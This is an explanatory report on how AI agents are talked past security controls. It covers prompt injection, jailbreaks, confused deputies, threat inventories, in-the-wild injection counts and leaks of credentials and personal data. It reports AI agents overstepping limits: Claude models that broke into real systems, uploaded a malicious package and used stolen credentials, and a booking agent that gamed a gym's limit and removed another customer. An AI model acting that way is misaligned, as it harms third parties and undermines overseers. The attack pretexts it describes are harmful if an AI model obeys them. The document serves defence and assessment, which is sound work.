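# Misuse risks when AI agents are talked past security controls: data leaks, restricted access and forbidden content

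## What a security control is and how an agent can be talked past it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as search, email, databases or code. A security control is a rule or mechanism that limits who may see data, use a system or obtain certain content. Examples include passwords, the permissions on a shared folder and a company's rule that its assistant must not write malware. Organisations now often rely on an agent to enforce such controls. A support agent checks who a customer is before it changes the address on an account. An office assistant that can open every file in the company should show each employee only the files that employee is allowed to see. If somebody persuades the agent to skip the check, the control has failed, even though nobody guessed a password or found a software bug.

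### Why tools and permissions raise the stakes

A chatbot that only writes text can do harm only through how people use that text, whereas an agent can take harmful actions itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that generative AI makes content for people to use, while an agentic system adds tools, outside data, memory and planning, and can act without a person stepping in. It also says that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

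So the risk depends both on how easily the model is fooled and on the agent's reach, meaning all the data it can read and all the actions it can take with its permissions. Suppose two agents run on the same model and are equally easy to fool. If one can only look up a shop's opening hours, an attacker gains almost nothing by fooling it. If the other can read the payroll and send email, the same trick could expose everyone's salary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gauges this risk by asking what the worst case would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This is a planning assumption rather than a forecast, since many attempts fail, but it has the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of the model.

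The standard way to limit an agent's reach is least privilege, which means giving it only the permissions its current task needs. Organisations often grant more. The Australian guidance mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Reach also includes credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a system. An agent needs its own credentials to use its tools, and an agent that reads a mailbox can also read any login codes that arrive there.

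### Controls in code and controls in the agent's judgement

A control enforced in code applies whatever the agent decides, while one left to the agent's judgement works only if the agent follows it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the difference with a customer support worker, human or AI, who can give refunds. The worker has rules about who deserves one, but the employer expects some customers to lie. A separate system therefore caps how much any customer can get, however convincing their story is.

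Most things worth protecting can have either kind of control, or both.

| Control | Enforced in code | Left to the agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The account system refuses to change an email address until the customer types in a code from the old address | The agent asks some questions and decides whether the caller sounds like the account holder |
| File permissions | The file server returns only documents that the person asking may open | The agent can open every document, and its instructions tell it to keep salaries to the personnel team |
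| Outgoing data | The mail server rejects any message from the agent to an address outside the company | The agent's instructions tell it not to send confidential material to outsiders |
| Content rules | A children's tutoring app displays only answers from a library that staff have approved | The model's training and instructions tell it to refuse unsuitable requests |

Content rules are hard to enforce in code because software can easily compare an email address with a list, but cannot easily tell what a paragraph is for. A library of approved text doesn't help an assistant that has to write new text. Developers therefore often add a filter that is itself an AI model. The filter runs regardless of what the agent decides, so it counts as a control in code, but its result still depends on a model's judgement. OpenAI reports that such filters, when applied to incoming text, usually miss well-developed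 attacks because detecting them has become as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

A control can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose the refund system pays out only when a field marked "identity confirmed" contains a yes, and the agent fills in that field. Although the software always checks the field, the control still depends on the agent's judgement.

Controls in code can also fail. Some systems check permissions only once, at start-up, and the Australian guidance warns that an attacker can then exploit a permission that should no longer apply. Sometimes the check itself has a bug, which is how Meta explained the 2026 takeovers of Instagram accounts through its AI support tool, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). Engineers can fix such a bug, but they have no comparable repair for a model's openness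 to persuasion, because of how language models process text.

### Why a model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data

A language model receives its input as one long run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. That run includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of any email or web page the agent has opened. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and task data into a single input, and that an attacker can write data that reads like an instruction.

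Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they have no separate place for commands and only ever predict the next token. He grants that developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give more weight to its instructions, or by marking which parts of the input are data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard security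 boundary.

Some evidence from inside a model also supports this argument. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared 300 samples of instruction text with 300 of user text, measuring how far apart the two groups lay in the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The distance rose from about 0.61 at the first layer measured to about 0.91 at layer 8, then fell at each later measurement up to layer 31, close to the output. The researchers interpret this as the model partly separating instructions from user text, then losing the distinction before it matters. The evidence doesn't prove the argument, since it comes from a compressed version of one small model. The samples also came from different collections, so some of the distance may reflect style or subject.

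Models don't obey everything they read. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of that try to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail, because training leads the model to refuse. But training doesn't guarantee refusal, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent break a stated rule. That rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. CAISI tested an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, written for that model with help from the UK AI Security Institute, worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the jump is a good reason to distrust any low success rate measured with old attacks.

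### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and confused deputies

Manipulation usually involves a pretext, which is a false account of who is asking, why, or what the situation is, given to make an agent comply.

- Direct prompt injection is manipulation of an agent by the person talking to it. A visitor tells a recipe site's assistant that its cooking-only rule ended this morning, and gets a poem about trains.
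- Indirect prompt injection is manipulation through instructions placed in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or email. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening system to approve the applicant for interview.
- A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content or do work that its rules forbid. A pupil gets a polite homework tutor to swear by asking it to play a pirate.
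- A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone who lacks them tricks into using them on their behalf. An employee who cannot open the director's diary asks the office calendar agent, which can, and it lists the director's appointments.

The idea of a confused deputy is decades older than AI agents. In the original example, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a folder that also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills because it never checked whose authority it was using. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because programmers can't fully fix this flaw in a model, as they can in the compiler.

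Several of these terms can apply to a single message because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Direct" and "indirect" describe where the manipulation came in, "jailbreak" means that a rule about content or work failed, and "confused deputy" refers to whose permissions made the damage possible. Usage also varies between organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a user's own malicious input as prompt injection, whereas OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* keeps the term for a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. Anyone comparing two companies' test results should check which meaning each company uses.

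Early injections were often bare commands. OpenAI now finds that the most effective real ones look more like social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of breaking machines. Outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025. The attack was an ordinary-looking office email about a restructuring, with a false assurance that the assistant had authority to process employee records. It worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. Developers' safeguards also help against jailbreaks, but users can still get leading models to do harmful tasks by prompting them in certain ways, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

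The person manipulating the agent is a threat actor, meaning a person or group that would exploit a failure, such as a criminal, a state service or an insider. In the Australian guidance's insider example, an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and, in the same request, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who is asking. Criminals who run their own agents to attack other people's systems are a separate problem, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between the two.

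### Leaks, restricted access and forbidden content

An agent that is talked past a security control can fail in three ways. It can leak data to someone not entitled to it, give an unauthorized person access to a restricted account, record or system, or produce forbidden content, which is any material or work that its rules exclude.

A leak depends on who receives the data, so an agent that only reads a confidential file has not leaked it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of attack tests built on real agent applications, includes an office agent that learns client details in a private conversation with an administrator. The agent may use them to help the administrator but must not post them in a group chat. An agent's claim that it disclosed a secret does not prove a leak, so the test software checks whether the protected information appeared in the group chat.

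One failure can produce all three outcomes. Suppose an assistant can read its user's email, calendar and cloud files and can send mail. The user makes a harmless request for a summary of a shared document, and the assistant follows an instruction that an attacker planted in it. The assistant leaks data by emailing the user's largest files to the attacker. It gives the attacker restricted access by forwarding a login code from the inbox, which lets the attacker, who already has the password, into the user's account. It produces forbidden content by writing a personalised phishing email, a message designed to trick its reader into opening a harmful link, to everyone the user is meeting that day. All these actions use permissions the assistant already had. CAISI's testers tried versions of them as separate tasks, and some worked far more often than others, so an attacker will not always achieve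 all three outcomes.

### Carelessness and the agent's own initiative

An agent can break a rule without being talked into it. In joint tests by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026), agents leaked data through carelessness, with no attacker present.

An agent may also work around an obstacle on its own initiative. In August 2026 Australia's ABC reported on a man who had asked an agent to book him a place in a popular gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not asked for. The agent could not undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026),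 and the Australian authorities treated the case as an example of specification gaming, where a system reaches its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Nobody had given the agent a pretext or planted an instruction. The booking limit was also a control in code, and it failed because the code had a flaw and the agent looked for a way around the limit.

The distinction matters when deciding what to fix. Training a model to recognise manipulation does little for an agent that attaches the wrong spreadsheet by mistake, or for one that looks for ways around a booking limit on its own. Narrower permissions help in all of these cases, since an agent cannot send a file it cannot open, whatever its reason for trying. The causes can also combine in one incident. Someone who knows that an office assistant tends to share too much can ask it an ordinary question, with no false story, and keep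 whatever it returns.

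## Listing the controls and the people who can influence the agent

An assessor begins by listing every security control that depends on the agent or limits it. For each control, the assessor records what enforces it, who can supply text that the agent reads, and what the agent can reach. The work is mostly reading configuration files and asking the people who built the system how it behaves. It does not require carrying out an attack or judging how clever attackers are.

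### Filling in the columns

The enforcement column is easy to get wrong, because a rule in the agent's instructions and a rule in a server's code look the same in normal use. An engineer can tell them apart by using the agent's credentials to make the forbidden request directly, without the model, in a test copy of the system. If the database returns the record, only the agent's judgement was protecting it. If the database rejects the request, the engineer still has to check that the rejection doesn't depend on a field that the agent fills in.

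To find out who can influence the agent, the assessor should start from the raw text that reaches the model, because staff may see something different on their screens. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They found that 3.4% contained text that GitHub does not display. Nearly all of this text was innocent, such as guidance left over from a template, but an agent that receives the raw text reads it along with everything else. One bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project looked routine to the project's maintainers, but its raw text also contained a message for the project's own agent.

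The assessor then asks who could have written any part of that text. Some authors are easy to miss. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs, which are records of a computer system's activity, and run commands to repair faults. Logs often include text from outside the system, such as whatever somebody typed into a login form, so a stranger may be able to write part of a line that appears to come from the system itself.

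The reach column should include permissions that nobody has asked the agent to use. Permissions also combine, so an agent that can read a customer list and send email to any address can email the list to anyone, even if the designers thought of reading and sending as separate features. David C's question about what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools is a good way to fill in this column.

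### An online shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads orders, sends email and changes account details. Customers log in and talk to it in a chat window. It also answers messages sent to the shop's support email address, and it sees the gift messages, delivery notes and courier updates attached to an order.

| Control | What enforces it | Who can put words in front of the agent | Within reach if the control fails |
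|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may see only their own orders | The agent's judgement. The order database returns any order the agent requests | Chat users, people who email support, anyone who writes a gift message or delivery note | Every customer's name, address and purchases |
| A change of email address needs a code sent to the old address | Code, except that the agent may skip the step for customers who have lost their old mailbox | Chat users, people who email support | Control of any customer's account |
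| Order details go only to the customer who placed the order | The agent's judgement. The mail server accepts any recipient | Chat users, people who email support, writers of gift messages, the courier | Anything the agent can read, sent to anyone |
| Emails may deal only with orders and accounts | The agent's judgement, and a filter that is itself an AI model | Chat users, people who email support, writers of gift messages, the courier | Fraudulent messages from the shop's genuine address |
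| A delivery address cannot change after dispatch | Code. The warehouse system rejects the change | Chat users, people who email support, the courier | Nothing, because the agent cannot override the warehouse |

The email-address row would probably surprise the shop most. Its engineers built a sound check but let the agent bypass it, because customers do lose access to old mailboxes. With that exception, an attacker who cannot get the code needs only a convincing story about a lost mailbox, so the assessor should count the control as one left to the agent's judgement.

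The people column differs from row to row because the agent opens different text for different tasks. These differences offer less protection than they seem to, because tasks in the same conversation share one input. If the agent looks up an order and changes an email address in one conversation, the author of a gift message could try to influence the address change too. Unless the developer starts each task with a fresh input, it is safer to assume that anyone who appears in one row can influence every row.

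The warehouse row needs little more work, because nothing anyone tells the agent changes what the warehouse system accepts. Somebody should still check that system for ordinary bugs.

### Who can put words in front of the agent

Users have the most opportunity to influence the agent because they talk to it directly, read each reply and can try a new story after every refusal. They can also paste in a document that someone else wrote, which may contain an attack they don't know about. They cannot give the agent a permission it lacks. The login system can show the shop's agent which account is in use, but anything else users say about themselves is only a claim, for instance that they are the account holder's husband or work in the shop's fraud team.

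Someone using a stolen customer account is already logged in as that customer, so controls in code that rely on the login let them through. They can read that customer's orders without deceiving the agent. They need a pretext only to reach another customer's records or to get past a fresh check, such as a code sent to a phone they don't have. A stolen employee account is more serious because it may come with an assistant that can search years of mail and shared files in minutes.

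An attacker who writes a page, email or document can influence the agent without speaking to it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that this attacker only needs to place content where the agent will read it, including in database records and replies from other programs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that such an attack may work without any direct input from the user. An assistant that sorts incoming mail on its own could be attacked this way.

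Attackers who plant instructions in text usually write them once, in advance, without knowing when an agent will read them or what else it will be doing. They normally don't see the agent's answer, so to steal data they need the agent to send it somewhere they can look. Some can study their target first, though. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in GitHub's bug reports, code changes and comments, nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's own workflow files, which the attackers must have read first.

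The text used in an attack can look harmless. In one of the GitHub cases, a coding agent built features for a small chat game from its users' requests. One user asked for a new command that would also award the requester a million points, and asked that this part stay secret during review. The attacker needed only to submit a request, because the agent's job was to build what users asked for. Other attacks may contain no request. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection* describes research from July 2026 in which attackers give an agent false information about, for example, who sent an email or whether an earlier step has already run, and let it continue its proper task. A filter that searches for commands would find little in such text.

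The provider of a tool or service writes the answers to the agent's requests. This is a privileged position because the agent has asked for the answer and needs it to continue. The provider can't see the agent's other files or conversation unless the agent sends them, but it can ask for them.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing company, through an AI agent when ordinary queries began to fail. In some of the error responses, Alibaba Cloud instructed the agent to provide information that the queries did not need: the computer's login name and public internet address, the location of the project's code, the agent's model, and the task, instructions and tools it had been given.

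On 2 December 2026 the company admitted that it had sent the prompts. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop using prompts as countermeasures. The developer supplied nothing, and no agent is known to have complied, although the company has not said whether it received any data. A high request rate also doesn't explain why the developer later got the same response to a single request.

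Before the admission, the developer had repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, a digital proof of which company runs it. The certificate was valid, so an agent that trusted any authenticated reply from its own cloud provider would have had no reason to object. Each connected service therefore needs its own entry in the inventory, among the people who can influence the agent, even if its owner is reputable.

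Another agent can pass on a request, a result or a claim that somebody has approved something. It can't hand over authority it doesn't have, as long as the receiving system checks. A receiving agent that accepts the claim without checking becomes a confused deputy for whoever misled the first agent.

A message that appears to come from another agent may come from a person. Many projects on GitHub let their agents coordinate through hidden comments, in which one agent claims a task or tells the next what to do. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 such messages, two thirds of all the hidden text aimed at AI that they confirmed in bug reports, code changes and comments. Across ten projects, a total of 47 messages recorded an approval or a bypassed check. If a project's agents act on the text alone, anyone who can comment can forge an approval.

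### False beliefs that make agents give way

An agent can know its rules and still break them if it has the facts wrong, because most rules have conditions. The shop's agent is allowed to discuss an order with the customer who placed it, so an attacker can claim to be that customer without disputing the rule. "Belief" here means only the account of the situation on which the agent acts.

Real attackers rely heavily on cover stories. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted the techniques that attackers had used on live websites to get past a model's safeguards. Social engineering made up 85.2% of them. Attackers presented their instructions as security updates or as legitimate testing or compliance work.

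The simplest false belief is that the requester is authorised. A caller poses as a manager, or an attacker hides text on a page and attributes it to an administrator. The lie works when the agent can't check it or doesn't. In the shop, the agent should trust a chat message supposedly from the fraud team no more than any other chat message, because staff have a separate channel.

A claim that the work is a defensive test is harder to judge, since security staff do ask for help with attacks in order to stop them. In 2025, the people behind an espionage campaign falsely told Claude that their work was authorised defensive testing. The hidden message in the Gemini CLI bug report used a related pretext, an invented maintenance mode in which the agent's only task was to verify the system. The supposed verification would have put the project's access token where it could leak.

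Nakibly and Babo excluded a probe from their count if it was harmless and demonstrably a test, for example because it pointed the agent at an address that cannot receive data. They kept probes that asked an agent to run commands and merely claimed to be tests, because "an unverifiable claim of testing costs an attacker nothing". An organisation can apply the same standard to its agent. A real test has an owner, a list of permitted targets and a date, and staff can record these where the person making the request cannot edit them.

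An agent that believes a refusal is only a fault treats the control as an obstacle. For example, a customer tells a shop's agent that the confirmation codes aren't arriving today and asks it to skip that step. The claim is persuasive because it is sometimes true, but a broken check doesn't give anyone permission to skip it. Alibaba Cloud's responses put agents under similar pressure, because a query had failed and the message presented the missing details as what the service required. An agent may also reach this belief on its own. A study covered in the section on limiting the harm looks at what agents do after a refusal.

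An agent may also believe that its surroundings are simulated, so it has no victims to worry about. The best evidence on this belief comes from an accident.

### Anthropic's simulation incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the real internet. This false account of their situation was unintentional, but it came from the source the models had most reason to trust.

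Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages for danger. One of them leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used these to enter that company's live database.

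Anthropic first said, on July 30, that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been told that everything was simulated. By September the company had changed its mind. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased and that they were reckless, because they had plenty of evidence that the systems were real.

To test this, the researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question.

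The researchers also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A single line stating that the host was live and not a replica stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. So the model could apply the rule against attacking real systems, but it did so reliably only when told explicitly that the target was real.

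Reminders quickly lost their effect. When the researchers added a message limiting the model to the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. The figure fell to 40% after the model had taken three more turns. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a written rule at the top of a long session.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into outside systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. The model stopped much more reliably when the researchers told it at the start that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. It then did so every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried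 eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company it had reached as real, but the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's, and the model treated the company as part of the exercise. In reruns, it answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no authorisation.

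The reruns confirm that permission affected this model's behavior far more than proof that its target was real. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of unaltered runs and in about 67% when the researchers added proof that the business was years old. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read and changed nothing. A firm message from the operator reduced it to zero.

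These results come from a handful of incidents in which Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards that come with its released products. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the task, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But each time they took such an action, they had first said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave in a real one.

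An agent's false belief can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

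The inventory should include the developer among the people who can influence the agent, because an honest mistake in the instructions can do as much damage as a lie. It should also list "the agent has no internet access" as a security control, and somebody should test that control from inside the agent's environment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

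### What attackers are doing outside the laboratory

The inventory records who could influence an agent. Several groups have tried to identify who attempts to do so, mostly by searching public text for indirect prompt injections.

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Researchers searched for phrases typical of instructions aimed at AI, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was not criminal. Site owners played pranks on AI assistants, asked for favourable mentions or tried to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages aimed to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files of anyone whose assistant followed them. Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, even though security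 researchers had published methods for them the year before.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the starting number, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. The scan also left out most social media. Google still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents have become more useful targets and attackers can now automate their work.

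*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) helps explain why so much of this text is harmless. The paper reports 12,075 confirmed injections among 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive, about one per 100,000. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them. People who supply content to a site, such as job advertisements, placed another 17.6%, and only 1.8% came from users' comments. Across these addresses and two smaller sources, 54 stock phrasings covered 95% of cases. Many of the injections were attempts by publishers to protect their content or expose automated visitors. The search relied on known phrases, so it could have missed a carefully worded attack.

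Unit 42 catalogued twelve live cases, some of them plainly criminal. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments, and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement reviewer in use. Other pages tried to make an agent buy a subscription, delete a database or reveal a company's contact details. Unit 42 graded the cases by what the attacker wanted, because it could rarely see whether an attack had worked. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the agent produce irrelevant output.

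Reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that attackers are motivated by money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the security company Zscaler's discovery of sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

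The newest count is the GitHub study from November 2026, which covers a place where agents often hold valuable permissions. It found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo found four more in the description pages of the two million most popular projects. The lower count makes sense because a project's own maintainers write its description page, and an attack there would target the agents of their own users. Anyone can file a bug report, and the agent that reads it often works with the project's own permissions.

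The attackers chose their targets with some care. More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a specific agent that the project runs, and 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. The most common goal, also in 19 attacks, was to steal the agent's secrets. In 16 attacks, the attacker tried to make the agent work for them, but 11 of these came from one account that used bait to try to make agents promote its own projects.

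The study also shows that automatic counts can be unreliable. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but when the researchers reviewed the results by hand, they found that only 32 of these were real. The classifier had given the other 11 real attacks a different label. A security product that reports hundreds of injection attempts a week may mostly be flagging project templates, agents' notes to one another and people discussing prompt injection.

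Apart from whatever Unit 42's customers happened to visit, these studies cover only text that anyone can look up. None of them covers private email, shared documents or support chats, which are the routes that matter most for the shop. A low rate of attempts on the public web is therefore weak evidence that the shop's agent is safe. A customer who wants somebody else's order can try the support chat directly and has no reason to put the attempt on a web page.

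## Sensitive data leaks and what attackers do with each kind of data

Some leaks do longer-lasting damage than others, because a company can cancel a leaked password the same day but can't change a patient's medical history. The assessor therefore needs to know what kind of data each item in the inventory's reach column is, who would want it and how long the damage from a leak would last.

| Kind of data | Where an agent meets it | Who wants it | Who gets hurt | How quickly the owner can undo the leak |
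|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Configuration files, logs, source code, login codes in a mailbox, the agent's own keys | Almost every threat actor, and brokers who resell access | The owner of the key, then the owner's customers | Minutes to cancel a key, longer to find out what the thief did with it |
| Identity and contact records | Customer databases, personnel files, calendars | Fraudsters, extortionists, state services, political activists | The people in the records | A phone number can change, but a date of birth cannot |
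| Payment and financial data | Orders, refunds, invoices, travel bookings | Card thieves, extortionists | Cardholders, banks, shops | Days for a card, longer for a bank account |
| Health data and private messages | Mailboxes, chat channels, personnel files, the agent's memory | Extortionists, state services, activists, people with a personal grudge | The patient or writer, and anyone they mention | Never |
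| Trade secrets and source code | Code repositories, meeting notes, price lists | Competitors, state services, extortionists | The company and its partners | Never for the secret itself |
| The agent's instructions and tool list | Every conversation | Anyone planning an attack on the agent, and rival developers | The operator, then whoever the agent's controls protect | Hours to rewrite the instructions, longer to change the tools |

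Much of the recent evidence on what thieves do with such data comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of its cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. These people stole the data by breaking into systems, usually starting with a credential they had found or stolen. The cases are good evidence of what each kind of data is worth to a thief, but not of how often agents leak it.

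### Credentials

Credentials are the most urgent kind of leak because a thief can use them to get every other kind of data in the table. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers started with a stolen developer token, a key that lets a programmer's software act on a company's systems. About three hours later, they had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment.

One supplier's credentials can also expose organisations that made no mistake. Another affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. An assessor at such a supplier should count every customer as a possible victim of one leaked key.

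An agent that runs on another company's model needs a key to that company's service, and thieves want those keys too. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an online identity company. According to Anthropic, such keys are attractive because thieves can sell them, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide their identity, since the activity appears under the owner's name. The owner may learn of the theft from an unexpected bill or from an investigator.

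Attackers can use stolen keys within seconds. Stony Brook University researchers published 300 decoy software packages, and somebody abused an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key from one of them 7.86 seconds after it went online, according to Markovic (2026), in *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes an operator who stole 53 planted AWS keys over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. Both experiments put keys where automated programs constantly search for them. A key that an agent emails to one attacker may sit unused for longer, but its owner shouldn't count on a delay.

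An owner who notices a leaked key can cancel it in minutes, but many owners don't notice or don't act. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,000 active AWS key pairs in public places. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the tested keys still worked. The 768 keys in the title each gave full control of an account.

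Cancelling the key may also come too late. ShinyHunters affiliates used their first credential to create new ones inside the victim's systems, so that they would still have access after the victim replaced the original. The key's owner also has to look for any credentials the attacker created.

### What happened to Dragos's planted keys

An agent that uses a hosted model sends the hosting company everything it reads, including any keys. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what happens to that material. Dragos put unique credentials and web links into about two million prompts and watched for anyone using them.

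*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests that ran from July to November 2026. The planted credentials included working AWS keys to empty accounts, so any use of a key meant that somebody had read the prompt. The tests exposed break-ins at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. Dragos thinks they almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well.

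The keys were stolen without anyone having to persuade an agent to do anything. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post about the experiment, reports that some came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Others leaked through an online marketplace for AI services, where sellers offered a model at the lowest price and kept copies of what customers sent. An assessor therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often agents leak credentials, but it does show that a key can leak from an agent's input while the agent follows all its rules.

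"Zero data retention", a provider's promise not to store requests, gave little protection because an intruder already inside the provider's systems can copy requests as they arrive. In two of the three break-ins, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. In response, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 services. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the findings did not show any breach of OpenRouter's own systems.

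An opened bait link doesn't always mean that someone stole data, though. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened the links in more than half of the prompts. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* also reports that the Chinese company MiniMax then admitted that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and that automated programs had opened them. MiniMax switched the process off and said it had found no evidence that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Customers who had asked for their data to be left alone may still object.

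### Identity and contact records

An AI support agent looks up customer records, and an AI personnel agent reads CVs, home addresses and identity numbers. Thieves often use such records to pressure the company that lost them. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to make the company pay. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

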